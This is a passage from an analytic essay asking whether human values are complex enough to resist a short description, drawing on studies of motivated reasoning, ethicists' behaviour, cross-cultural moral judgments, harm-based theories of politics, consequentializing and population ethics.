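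A simpler bias did survive in the work of Stagnaro and colleagues, who found that people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their political side. Some of this could have been reasonable, since anyone with good evidence that a policy works should be suspicious of a study that finds the opposite. Hutmacher and colleagues regard this as a basic difficulty for the whole field, because people usually believe what they want to be true, so the effects of belief and desire look alike. But after Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for prior beliefs, a gap of 8.1 points remained.

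Newer work also suggests that motivated reasoning is real but that reasoning skill doesn't make it worse. Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, had 504 people in the UK rate 4,963 news messages and found motivated reasoning on both political and non-political topics. On political topics, people who tended to think before answering were probably less prone to it, though the association was small.

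Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, found that people treat anecdotes as evidence when they like the conclusion, which is hard to explain as reasonable caution. He also found that many people approve of letting moral goals influence what they believe about facts. Those who disapproved of social and emotional bias showed no self-serving bias in his experiments. But even people who said that beliefs should follow the evidence gave extra weight to convenient anecdotes when they had a moral motive, as moral philosophers presumably often do.

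### How ethicists behave

Self-serving argument should be easiest to find where a moral conclusion would require the philosopher to give something up. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about behavior such as eating meat, giving to charity, voting and answering students' emails. On some issues, they could compare the answers with records of what people had done. Ethicists did not behave significantly better than the other two groups on any issue.

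One possible explanation is that ethicists use their skills to excuse whatever they were going to do anyway. If so, their moral standards should fit their conduct unusually well. Of the three groups studied, ethicists showed the closest match between attitudes and behaviour on voting, but the weakest on charity. They also held somewhat stricter views than the others about eating meat and giving to charity, but did not behave significantly better. People who argue mainly to excuse themselves would be unlikely to adopt standards they then fail to meet.

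This is evidence that crude self-interest doesn't explain what ethicists believe. It is weaker evidence against subtler motives, since holding a demanding moral theory can also improve a philosopher's reputation or self-image. The survey relied partly on self-reports, and 42% of those invited did not reply.

### Whether disagreement follows interests

If interest and loyalty caused most moral disagreement, people should disagree most where they have most at stake. The 2020 survey of philosophers gives this idea only limited support. Whether to eat meat affects philosophers' daily lives more than most moral questions do, and they disagree about it a lot. But they disagree even more about ethical theory, and hardly anyone's life would be more comfortable if deontology were true. Philosophers also disagree about time and personal identity, where it is hard to think of an interest that could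 divide them.

Most philosophers agree on the questions about abortion and capital punishment, both of which are politically charged. Academic philosophers mostly lean left, so a shared political loyalty could explain some of their agreement. If so, agreement about cases is weaker evidence of a common moral rule than it first appeared.

Philosophers' careers can also give them a stake in an abstract question, as Chalmers suggests. This may explain why they rarely change sides, but not why each new generation, with no reputation to protect, divides among the same few theories. Students may copy their teachers, as Haidt's fourth link would predict, but young scientists may do the same, and they still agree on a great deal.

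The difference may be that experiments eventually correct scientists' biases. In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, every table had a right answer that anyone could work out, and political bias changed accuracy by only about nine points. A bias of the same strength could matter much more in ethics if nobody can check the answer.

Personality may also divide philosophers without giving them a motive to favor one side. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that extraversion predicted experts' judgments about free will. Extraverts have nothing obvious to gain from either answer. Unlike the order in which people read two thought experiments, personality stays fairly stable through life, so it could keep people disagreeing indefinitely.

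This is some reason to raise q, the probability that something would have prevented agreement even if values were simple. Motivated reasoning is common enough to contribute, but there is little evidence that it could keep philosophers from agreeing by itself, and they disagree too widely in areas where they have nothing to gain for it to be the only cause. A value of q near 0.8 would be justified only if there were other causes as well.

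### The taste for simple theories

Many philosophers prefer theories that explain a lot with a few principles. They may have learned this preference from science, or from Greek geometry, in which a handful of axioms yields hundreds of theorems. Someone who becomes attached to an elegant moral theory may spend years explaining away the values that don't fit it, which is also a bias, but one that favours simple theories.

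Philosophers' preference for simple theories strengthens the argument that human values are complex. If a short rule fit what people value, this preference should have helped philosophers discover and accept it sooner. If values are complex, the same preference would lead them to different simple theories that each fit some cases.

Suppose this taste for simple theories cuts the chance of missing one, in the earlier model, from 10% to 5%. With even prior odds, the probability that values are complex rises from 91% to 95% if q is zero, but only from 64% to 65% if q is 0.5. The taste makes little difference if something else would have stopped philosophers from agreeing on a simple theory.

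Not all philosophers prefer simple theories, since many are particularists. Philosophers also build careers on original objections, so they have a reason to keep disagreeing even with a theory that is simple and right.

### When a bias might be a value

So far, "bias" has meant something that leads people away from what they really value. This fits the liberals in the trolley experiments, who said that race should not count and then let it influence them. It less obviously fits the conservatives who minded American deaths more than Iraqi ones. In a separate survey by Uhlmann and colleagues, 87% of students said that a victim's nationality was morally irrelevant, but 13% thought it mattered. Some philosophers also defend special duties to compatriots. People who hold that view care more about compatriots out of loyalty, which is one of the things they value.

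Experiments alone can't settle who is right. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that calling a judgment biased requires a standard of unbiased judgment, and that choosing this standard is a normative question. A strict utilitarian may think that a father who saves his own child instead of two strangers has let his feelings distort his judgment, while the father may think that loving his child was a good reason to save them.

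Dismissing loyalty, family feeling and disgust as biases makes the remaining values look simpler, but only by deciding in advance which values to leave out. One partial test is whether people disown an influence once they learn about it, as the liberals presumably would have disowned the influence of race. Finding a general way to tell biases from values is much harder, and a machine built to infer what people want from how they behave faces the same problem.

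## Different circumstances and factual beliefs as an explanation

The father who saves his own child and the utilitarian who objects disagree about what matters. Many other moral disagreements look like theirs but are really about facts. Two people who both want fewer murders may argue about the death penalty for years because one of them thinks it deters murderers and the other doesn't. If enough moral disagreements are like this, people could share one short rule and still argue for centuries, because they would be applying it to different facts.

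### One rule in two villages

Suppose the rule is "do what prevents the most harm", and only deaths count as harm. Two villages have 100 people each, and each person needs one sack of grain to survive until the harvest.

The first village has 150 sacks, but ten people have none. They will die unless their neighbours share, and sharing would keep everyone alive, so it is a duty under the rule.

The second village has 100 people and faces famine. Sixty of them hold one sack of grain each, and the other 40 have none. If they divide the grain equally, everyone gets 0.6 of a sack and all 100 die. If the 60 keep their grain, the other 40 die. Under the same rule, equal sharing is wrong here.

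A visitor who recorded only the customs would report that the first village values generosity and the second doesn't. The rule can also favour sharing when food is short. If hunters come home empty-handed on random days, sharing insures every household against a bad day. Nobody could work out the rule from these customs without knowing a good deal about the food supply.

Three things can differ between people who reach opposite verdicts:

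- **Circumstances.** One village has 150 sacks and the other has 60.
- **Factual beliefs.** Both villages have the same amount of grain, but people in one expect the harvest in a month and people in the other expect it in six.
- **Basic values.** The villages have the same grain and the same expectations, but people in one think it is worse for some to live while others starve than for everyone to die together.

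People disagree about what ultimately matters only when their basic values differ. When their circumstances differ, they may not disagree at all, since each society could approve of the other's custom under the other's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of polygamy, which some societies accept and others condemn. If each society is implicitly judging polygamy only for itself, the two judgments are compatible, and both might follow from principles that everyone accepts. When factual beliefs differ, at least one side is wrong, but evidence could in principle settle the matter.

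We can write this as:

verdict = V(F)

Two people with the same basic values can reach different verdicts only if they see the facts differently. But nobody can observe basic values directly. An investigator who meets a surprising verdict can always keep the same assumption about the person's values and suppose that the person has a surprising belief. Similarly, any set of wants fits any behaviour, given a suitable assumption about how competently the person pursues them. To find out whether basic values differ, we need separate evidence about what people believe.

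### Whether any disagreement is left over

The philosopher Richard Brandt studied moral attitudes among the Hopi of Arizona and published his results in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived for long, and the adults did not object. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel little pain or are rewarded after death. He found none, and concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in a basic moral attitude.

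Michele Moody-Adams criticised this conclusion in 1997. She argued that what an act means to people depends on a large web of other beliefs, many of them unspoken, so an outsider can't easily rule out that one of these explains the difference. She also doubted that a few informants can speak for a whole culture, since its members argue with one another. These are good reasons to be cautious about Brandt's result, but if we can never know enough about another culture to establish basic disagreement, we can't establish basic agreement either. The contrast may also have been smaller than it looked, because plenty of white Americans hunted birds for sport.

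John Doris and Alexandra Plakias tried again in 2008 with better data. They used research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Nisbett and Cohen attributed this to a culture of honour in the South, in which people may respond harshly even to small insults. In one experiment, they sent employers letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In some letters he had killed a man who boasted of sleeping with his fiancée, and in others he had stolen a car. Southern employers responded more warmly to the killer than northern employers did, but not to the thief. This suggests a difference in moral judgment as well as in temper.

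Doris and Plakias argue that neither ignorance of the facts nor any other obvious distortion plausibly explains this difference. They tentatively conclude that it might persist even if everyone reasoned in ideal conditions. Critics reply that most people have never tried to reconcile their judgments about insults with their other principles, and that the experiments don't show what would happen if they did. It is also hard to say what would count as doing this properly, because philosophers disagree about the right method of reflection and about whether emotion distorts moral judgment or informs it.

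Nisbett and Cohen's own explanation makes honour rather like the custom of the famine village. Many early white settlers in the South came from herding regions, such as parts of Scotland, where a thief could drive off a family's whole livelihood in one night. A reputation for violent revenge deterred thieves, so someone who cared only about preventing harm to their family might have had good reason to answer every insult. Their descendants live in towns with police, but many still think that a man should answer an insult. Some may think so out of habit, and would stop if they noticed that the habit no longer had a purpose. Others may now value honour for its own sake, in which case an old circumstance has changed V.

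Philosophers care about these cases mainly because a disagreement that survived ideal reasoning might count against objective moral truth. The cases matter less to the question of whether values are complex. Even if Brandt was right that basic values vary between cultures, each culture's values could still have a short description. If he was wrong, one short rule might explain the values of every culture.

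### The same stories in many societies

An experimenter can at least hold the facts of a case constant by telling everyone the same story. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) did this with 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small traditional societies of hunters, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. In the stories, someone hit another person, poisoned a village well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the person acted on purpose or had a motive, while in others they acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the reputation of the person who did it.

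Across the ten societies combined, intention or motive raised the odds of a judgment one point harsher on a five-point scale about fivefold. The effect was strongest for theft, where the odds rose 20-fold, and weakest for the food taboo, where they rose 1.5-fold. Intention mattered most in the two Western societies and made no significant overall difference among the Himba herders of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

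People agreed more about some excuses than others. In every society, they judged hitting someone much less bad if it was in self-defence or the only way to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes were good excuses in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. The attacker's sincere belief that he was doing a weak person good by toughening him up was not an excuse in any society.

A shared rule could explain some of these differences. Barrett and colleagues note that people in Yasawa's part of the Pacific often have norms against guessing at others' reasons. If nobody can tell an accident from a lie about an accident, punishing both may prevent more harm. Americans similarly punish speeding whether or not the driver meant to speed. But the experimenters told participants which acts were accidents, so anyone who judged each case by what would prevent harm should have been more lenient.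 Perhaps the participants were following a custom that normally works. The researchers did not design the study to test such explanations, and also suggest that the differences may have arisen by historical chance.

The samples were also small. Each participant heard four of sixteen versions, so only about eight people per society heard any one of them. The overall differences between societies deserve more confidence than the results for single stories because they rest on more data. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected more broadly to the study's theory and methods in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (Cognition and Culture).

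A much larger study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), collected answers to three trolley cases from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website, with at least 200 from each country. On average, 81% would divert the trolley onto the side track, 72% would divert it in Thomson's loop case, and 51% would push the man off the footbridge. This order was the same in all 42 countries, although the percentages varied a good deal.

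Much of the variation was associated with relational mobility, or how easily people can replace their friends and partners. In the 23 countries with data on this, relational mobility had correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 with willingness to sacrifice one person. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, which is a greater disadvantage where friends are hard to replace.

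If they are right, circumstances affect moral judgments differently here than in the famine example. Everyone considered the same trolley dilemma, so its facts cannot explain the different answers. The people judging it differed in their social position. People in some countries may have concealed an unpopular opinion, or living there may have made pushing the man unthinkable to them.

These results support a short description to some extent. If people everywhere shared a scale of reluctance and differed only in where they drew the line, three average percentages and one extra number per country would be almost enough to describe the data. The gap between the side track and the loop seems to be about the same everywhere, but the gap between the loop and the footbridge varies, so each country needs at least one more number. The study also used only three cases, and its participants were volunteers,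 about a third of them young, college-educated men. This may be why they were more than twice as willing to push as the philosophers in the 2020 survey.

### Common rules and separate trends

In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues published an analysis of ethnographers' reports on 60 societies. They searched the reports for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property. They found 962 passages that indicated whether people considered such behaviour good or bad, and in 961 of them people considered it good. The exception came from the Chuuk islands in the Pacific, where people could admire someone who stole openly, because it showed that he wasn't afraid.

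This is strong evidence that people almost everywhere approve of the same general kinds of conduct. But it is weak evidence of what they do when the seven conflict, for instance when a superior orders someone to betray a brother. As with Ross's list of duties, most of the complexity could be in how people weigh the items on Curry's list against each other. The agreement also doesn't show that everyone has the same basic values. Any group that wants to survive needs cooperation, so people with different ultimate aims could end up with similar rules, and might stop agreeing if they no longer needed one another.

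If circumstances largely determine moral opinions, opinions should become more alike as circumstances do. In *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether national values have converged, using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Of the 40 values they examined, 27 had diverged. The spread between countries in how justifiable people think homosexuality is grew by 141%. Between the first and latest surveys in each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

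Wealth explains part of the pattern. Countries with similar incomes have tended to have similar values throughout the period, and most of the divergence is between rich Western countries and the rest. But although incomes rose by similar amounts in Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality grew faster in Canada. The importance people attached to hard work in children fell in Canada and rose in Hong Kong. Neighbouring countries have also become more alike, which suggests that people's values are influenced by those around them as well as by their own material conditions.

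Someone who believes in a single shared rule can reply that wealth is only one circumstance, and that Canada and Hong Kong also differ in schools, housing, religion and politics. This reply is fair, but it becomes less informative with every circumstance added. The survey questions also mix values with factual beliefs, since a person may oppose divorce because they think it damages children. The divergence has also slowed, so it may not be permanent.

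### Different beliefs about who can be harmed

The psychologist Kurt Gray has the most developed theory of how one shared rule could produce moral conflict. In *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, Gray and Pratt (2024) argue that all moral judgments have the perception of harm in common. On this theory, people compare an act with a mental template in which someone intentionally hurts someone vulnerable, and the closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. Haidt and his colleagues instead think that people have separate moral concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and that conservatives give more weight to the last three than liberals do.

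If everyone condemns harm, liberals and conservatives must disagree for another reason. Womick, Kubin and colleagues, including Gray (2026), argue from twelve studies in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* that the two sides make different assumptions about who is vulnerable. Liberals see more vulnerability than conservatives do in the environment and in marginalised groups such as undocumented immigrants. Conservatives see more than liberals do in powerful people, such as police officers, and in God and the Bible. Liberals also see larger differences in vulnerability between groups than conservatives do.

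In an earlier version of the work, *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues measured these assumptions by asking participants to rate from 1 to 5 whether a target was especially vulnerable to "being harmed", to "mistreatment" and to "victimization". In one study, 400 Americans rated six targets and judged six acts, such as detaining immigrants for long periods or burning the American flag. Political orientation alone explained 31% of the variation in judgments of the acts that liberals tend to condemn, and 21% for the acts that conservatives tend to condemn. The vulnerability ratings explained a further 11 and 10 percentage points. Orientation still predicted judgments after the ratings were included, so different assumptions about vulnerability explained only part of the disagreement.

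Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, reports that the same political differences appeared among 1,832 religious Americans, and that people on the far left and far right ranked the four kinds of target in a similar order. In another study, 186 participants chose which real charities would receive money, and they tended to choose those that helped whoever they considered vulnerable. The researchers also asked 506 people to judge a rich executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. Participants judged him less harshly if they had first written about how he might be vulnerable, and more harshly if they had written about the homeless person. All the participants were American, so nobody yet knows how well the results apply elsewhere.

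Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, says in the University at Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) that the disagreement comes from assumptions about vulnerability and not from values, which "aren't that different to begin with". In the formula, liberals and conservatives would have nearly the same V and a different F.

It is doubtful that the ratings measure only factual beliefs. "Mistreatment" and "victimization" are already moral words, because to mistreat someone is to treat them wrongly. A person who thinks that burning the flag is wrong might for that reason agree that the flag is vulnerable to mistreatment. The researchers anticipated part of this problem and asked 396 people whether sacred objects were, in some form, alive:

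| Target | Vulnerable (1–5) | Alive (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn baby or five-year-old | 4.60 | 4.86 |
| American flag or Bible | 2.38 | 1.40 |
| Frying pan or block of concrete | 1.36 | 1.06 |

Conservatives rated the flag and the Bible higher than liberals did on both scales, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the vulnerability is more than a metaphor. But the average participant rated these objects barely more alive than a frying pan, yet a full point more vulnerable. The researchers estimate that believing the objects were alive accounted for only about a quarter of the link between conservatism and seeing them as vulnerable. The rest could easily be reverence or loyalty, which are values. The experiment with the executive has a similar weakness, since writing about someone's troubles can create sympathy for them without changing any factual belief.

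Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto made a more general objection on the blog of SPSP, a society of social psychologists, in reply to earlier papers from Gray's group. They accept that harm is the most common moral concern, at least in Western cultures, but not that every other concern reduces to it. They also point out that the theory replaces one question with another, namely why liberals and conservatives see harm in different places. The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib, calls the theory a tautology for this reason. He cites Gray's own example of football fans, who see an injured victim when their player falls and a faker when an opponent does. Kling infers that loyalty affects who seems vulnerable, so loyalty can't be merely a result of seeing harm.

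Some researchers also think that people condemn an act first, perhaps out of disgust, and perceive harm in it afterwards. In *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, defenders of the harm theory reply that, according to a meta-analysis, exposing people to something disgusting, such as a bad smell, does not make their moral judgments harsher. Changing a nappy is also disgusting, but nobody thinks it is wrong. This is a good argument against disgust as the main cause of condemnation, but it doesn't show that people perceive harm first.

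Even if the theory were right, human values could still be complex, because "harm" may be no easier to define briefly than "happiness". A definition that covers a hungry child, a coral reef, an insulted police officer and a burned flag might have to be very long, and it could include most of what people value.

### Philosophers who share the facts

Differences in circumstances and factual beliefs explain disagreement between societies much better than disagreement between philosophers. Two philosophers may work in the same department and read the same news, and still disagree about the footbridge case, where the facts are stipulated.

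Philosophers also agree more about cases than about theory, which is the opposite of what we would expect if different circumstances and factual beliefs explained their disagreement. People who apply one rule to different facts should agree about the rule and disagree about cases, like two doctors who both want the patient to live but expect different results from an operation.

Some moral disagreements between philosophers do depend on their factual beliefs or circumstances. Philosophers who argue about eating fish may disagree about whether fish feel pain. Religious beliefs can matter even in moral theory, since Sidgwick's conflict between self-interest and duty would disappear for anyone sure that God rewards the dutiful. Philosophers have also lived in very different societies over two thousand years. Aristotle remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves,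 so his defence of slavery depended partly on the technology of his time. But philosophers who agree about all these things still divide into consequentialists and deontologists.

This explanation should therefore raise q, the probability that something other than complexity would have prevented agreement, only a little. In the earlier model with even prior odds, raising q from 0.5 to 0.55 would lower the probability that values are complex from 64% to 62%.

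It does more damage to a different argument for complexity, which starts from the enormous variety of customs around the world. Tide tables for the world's ports would fill many volumes, but the law of gravitation fits on one line. The tables are long because coastlines and seabeds are complicated. In the same way, the description length of a set of moral verdicts has an upper limit:

K(verdicts) ≤ K(rule) + K(facts) + a constant

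A short rule can therefore produce a long list of verdicts if the facts are complicated enough. Physicists can use equations and the shape of a coast to predict when the tide will rise, but nobody can yet use a moral rule and a society's circumstances to predict its customs nearly as accurately. The comparison between Canada and Hong Kong suggests that the obvious circumstances leave a lot unexplained.

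Complex circumstances can also make people's values more complex. Suppose a herder retaliates against insults only because this protects his sheep. His aim is simple, and the danger around him explains his behaviour. If his great-grandson works in an office and still cares about honour for its own sake, his circumstances no longer explain this concern, so a description of his values has to include honour.

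## Underdetermination and the possibility that there is no single answer

Philosophers who share the facts and reason without bias could still disagree if their evidence fits more than one theory. Philosophers of science have a homely example of this. A passenger on a platform wonders why the train is late. A broken engine, a missing driver or a faulty signal would each explain the delay, and nothing the passenger can see favours one explanation over the others. In ethics the evidence consists mainly of judgments about cases, and it can leave a question open in three ways:

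- Rival theories may agree about every possible case and disagree only about why acts are right or wrong.
- They may agree about the cases people have considered so far but disagree about new ones.
- The question may have no answer. Sampson mentions ancient debates about whether the moon is male or female, which no evidence could have settled.

Baumann, in *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, uses "underdetermination" only for theories that fit all the judgments equally well, and excludes cases where there are too few shared judgments or no correct one. The three situations may look the same to philosophers in the middle of a dispute, but they have very different implications for whether human values are complex.

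### Same verdicts, different reasons

Suppose Anna follows a rule against lying, and one lie from her would stop two other people from telling a lie each. The rule forbids her to lie. A consequentialist who thinks all lies are equally bad would say she should lie, since one lie is less bad than two.

Some philosophers think that they can turn Anna's rule into a form of consequentialism. James Dreier called this "consequentializing" in 1993, and *Going Algorithmic*, a chapter of Baumann's book, describes how to do it. The outcome of an act must include everything that would be true if Anna performed it, so one result of her lying is that she has lied. That isn't enough, because two lies still outweigh one. Nor does it help to declare that Anna's lies are worse than anyone else's, because then her friend Ben would have to lie whenever this stopped Anna from lying. The solution is to give each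 person a separate ranking of outcomes, in which that person's own lies count as especially bad:

| What Anna does | Her lies | Others' lies | Value if all lies count equally | Value if her own count tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 1 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| Tells the truth | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

Under the ranking in the last column, Anna should tell the truth, and under Ben's ranking he should do the same when the lie would be his own. But Anna should still lie to prevent eleven lies by other people. To reproduce an absolute ban, we would have to rank outcomes first by how many lies she tells and use other people's lies only to break ties.

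Robert Nozick dismissed a similar strategy as gimmicky. Paul Hurley objects that the ranking can be an "explanatory fifth wheel", because the consequentializer works out which acts are wrong and then ranks the outcomes to match. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, another chapter of the book, replies that someone could have reached the same ranking independently, by adjusting their judgments about acts and outcomes until they fitted together. Hurley's objection is a good reason to doubt that the ranking explains why lying is wrong, but the ranking and the rule still imply the same thing about what Anna should do.

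If every moral theory could be rewritten like this, consequentialism would be empty. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that it is not, provided that consequentialists must all use one complete ranking of outcomes. A theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality.** If two people face the same options, the same ones are right for both.
- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always right.
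- **Dominance.** If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

Anyone who always picks the best of a finite set of outcomes, using one shared ranking, will meet all three conditions. To prove the converse, Brown builds a ranking from the theory's verdicts on pairs: y ranks at least as high as x if y is a right choice when x is the only alternative. Because the theory allows no dilemmas, it gives a verdict on every pair.

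The verdicts on pairs must also form a consistent ranking. Suppose instead that y is right against x, and z is right against y, but z is wrong against x. When all three are available, dominance makes z wrong because it is wrong against x. If y were right, dominance would make z wrong against y alone, which it isn't, so y is wrong too. Likewise, if x were right, y would be wrong against x alone, which it isn't, so x is also wrong. No option is then right, which contradicts the second condition. Agent neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

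Several familiar views break one of the conditions. Anna's rule isn't agent-neutral. An absolute ban on violating rights produces a dilemma if every option violates someone's rights. Brown illustrates a failure of dominance with a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the greatest well-being available. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the option worth 80 is wrong, because the threshold is 96. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80, so the option worth 80 becomes right even though the one worth 100 is still available.

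Brown also considers combining everyone's personal rankings into one. But Anna's rule doesn't settle how her lying, from her point of view, compares with Ben's lying, from his. Many combined rankings would fit the personal ones, so there would be no single thing for everyone to maximise. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues, against Brown and others, that agent-neutral consequentialism can include personal constraints. The dispute is largely about what counts as consequentialism.

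Brown's method of building a ranking is more useful for questions about complexity. A short program could produce the ranking from a theory's verdicts on pairs, and another could recover the verdicts by picking the top option. Where a ranking exists, its description and the description of the verdicts therefore differ in length by at most a small constant. This holds whether the theory is a long list of duties or a short rule. But we shouldn't assume that all values take the form of a ranking, since no fixed ranking of outcomes reproduces the 80% theory, even though that theory can be stated in one sentence.

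Derek Parfit reached a similar kind of agreement by a different route. In *On What Matters* (2011) he looked for the best version of each of three traditions:

- Kantians should hold that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
- Consequentialists should hold that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
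- Contractualists, who base morality on agreement, should hold that everyone ought to follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

Parfit argued that Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists are "climbing the same mountain on different sides" because their theories lead to the same principles. He thought that everyone has reasons to want things to go best from an impartial point of view, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh these. On this view, the principles everyone could rationally will are the ones that would make things go best, and they are probably also the ones nobody could reasonably reject.

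Many philosophers doubt that Parfit succeeded. Someone who would have to make a large sacrifice under the best principles might rationally refuse to will them. Members of all three traditions have also complained that he misrepresented their view. The consequentialists he describes choose rules by their results, but act consequentialists, who judge each act separately, disagree most with everyone else. He also left out virtue ethics, the most popular theory in the 2020 survey.

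Parfit hoped the agreement would make it more credible that there are moral truths. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, grants that the theories agree but argues that this creates a new problem, because they still give incompatible explanations. A consequentialist thinks an act is right because of the results of accepting certain principles, while a Kantian thinks it is right because of what everyone could will. If both explanations fit every verdict, it is equally reasonable to believe either. They can't both be true, so perhaps we shouldn't believe either.

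This argument depends on verdicts about acts being the only evidence. But a philosopher might prefer one explanation because it is simpler or fits better with what else we know. It can also be unclear what counts as a verdict. Suppose a president could prevent a series of terrorist attacks only by torturing a prisoner. A consequentialist may say that torture is right. Some opponents of consequentialism say that the president should do it but will still have acted wrongly. The two sides agree about what to do, but they may disagree about whether the president should feel guilty or resign.

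Disagreement between moral theories that reach the same verdict in every case is almost no evidence about how complex those verdicts are, whatever it means for moral truth. Such theories are like different programs with the same output, so their verdicts have the same description length. Kantians and consequentialists could argue about why an act is wrong whether the full set of wrong acts had a short description or only a very long one.

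Ralph Wedgwood, replying to an essay in the National Humanities Center's *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement* (2010), suggests that much disagreement among moral philosophers is like this. Nearly all of them agree that people should normally keep promises, avoid lying and help those in need, and he thinks that trolley problems are almost the only concrete cases on which their theories divide them. That overstates the agreement, because philosophers also disagree sharply about eating animals. But his point is still a good reason to raise q, the chance of some other obstacle to agreement, when the disagreement is about theory.

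### Cases that ordinary judgments don't reach

Some moral theories agree about nearly every choice people have had to make but disagree greatly about other cases. The clearest examples come from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

Let T be the total well-being in a world and n the number of people who ever live there. Three ways to measure the value of the world are:

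- total view: T
- average view: T / n
- critical-level view: T − c × n

Here c is the well-being a new life must have before adding it makes the world better. If n is the same in every option, all three views rank the options identically, whatever the value of c. We therefore can't distinguish between the views using judgments about how to treat a fixed group of people, however many we collect.

The views can disagree when the number of people, n, changes. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with excellent lives worth 100 each, and another has 2,000 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 each. The second world has twice the total, so it is better on the total view. Parfit called this type of result the Repugnant Conclusion. On the average view, the first world is far better. On the critical-level view, the second world is better only if the critical level, c, is below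 about 0.5.

Most people dislike the Repugnant Conclusion, which gives them some evidence against the total view. But the average view has an equally unwelcome result. If everyone alive is in torment, with lives worth −100, adding more people at −90 raises the average and so counts as an improvement. A critical level of 10 avoids both results, but then adding someone with a mildly happy life worth 5 makes the world worse. Few people have firm opinions about whether the critical level should be 7 or 12, or whether there should be one at all.

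Infinite worlds are harder still. Suppose there are infinitely many happy people and infinitely many sad ones, spread over infinitely many planets. The same people could be arranged so that every planet has two happy people for each sad one, or two sad people for each happy one. If only people's lives matter, the two arrangements are equally good, since every person is as well off in one as in the other. If we add up well-being over larger and larger regions of space, the first arrangement is much better. The two methods always agree in a finite world, because a large enough region includes everyone, so no judgment about a finite world can help us choose between them.

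In such areas, several short theories and a huge number of long ones fit the known judgments. For example, the critical level could be 10 or a number with a thousand arbitrary decimal places. If the known judgments leave 100 yes-or-no questions open, there are 2^100 ways to answer them, or about 10^30. A few follow from a short rule, but most are no easier to describe than a list of 100 separate answers. Someone may have good reasons to prefer the short theories, but the judgments collected so far don't favour them. A person's behaviour can similarly fail to settle what they want.

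New cases can explain only some of the historical disagreement. Henry Sidgwick noticed in 1874 that total and average happiness can conflict, but philosophers did little detailed work on population ethics until the late twentieth century. By then, Kantians and utilitarians had long been arguing about lies and promises. Gaps in the evidence are therefore a better explanation for why nobody has finished a theory than for why philosophers divided into rival schools.

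More evidence would settle these disputes only if people have values that bear on them. A person who thought about population ethics for long enough might discover what they had cared about all along, or they might have to make up a view. If they had to make one up, their existing values did not determine where reflection would lead, and there was no answer to find.

### Questions with no answer

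J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that there are no objective moral values, partly because moral codes differ so much between societies. People seem to approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, he thought, instead of living that way because they have perceived that monogamy is right. He called this the argument from relativity. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, restates it as an inference to the best explanation:

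1. People disagree deeply and widely about morality.
2. The best explanation is that their opinions reflect their cultures and ways of life, and not an independent moral reality.
3. So moral opinions probably don't reflect such a reality.

Enoch points out that the conclusion allows for moral facts that nobody can detect, though this would be little comfort to anyone who believes in moral facts.

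Brian Leiter, whose essay Wedgwood was answering, takes from Friedrich Nietzsche a version of the argument that concentrates on philosophers. He starts from their long failure to agree on any basic principle. Many of them had time, education and enough money not to care about pleasing anyone, and Leiter finds it hard to believe that ignorance, irrationality or partiality kept all of them from the truth. He thinks they disagree because different theories satisfy different psychological needs and there are no moral facts to rule any of them out. On this view, a philosopher can construct an apparently good argument for almost any moral theory, because some people's needs will always make its premises attractive.

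Leiter's description of the disagreement may be too stark. Wedgwood points out that philosophers often defend theories they only partly believe. Someone might give one theory a probability of 40% and two rivals 30% each, and spend a career defending the first. A colleague who gives 40% to one of the rivals and 30% to each of the other two theories would look like a lifelong opponent, although their beliefs are nearly the same.

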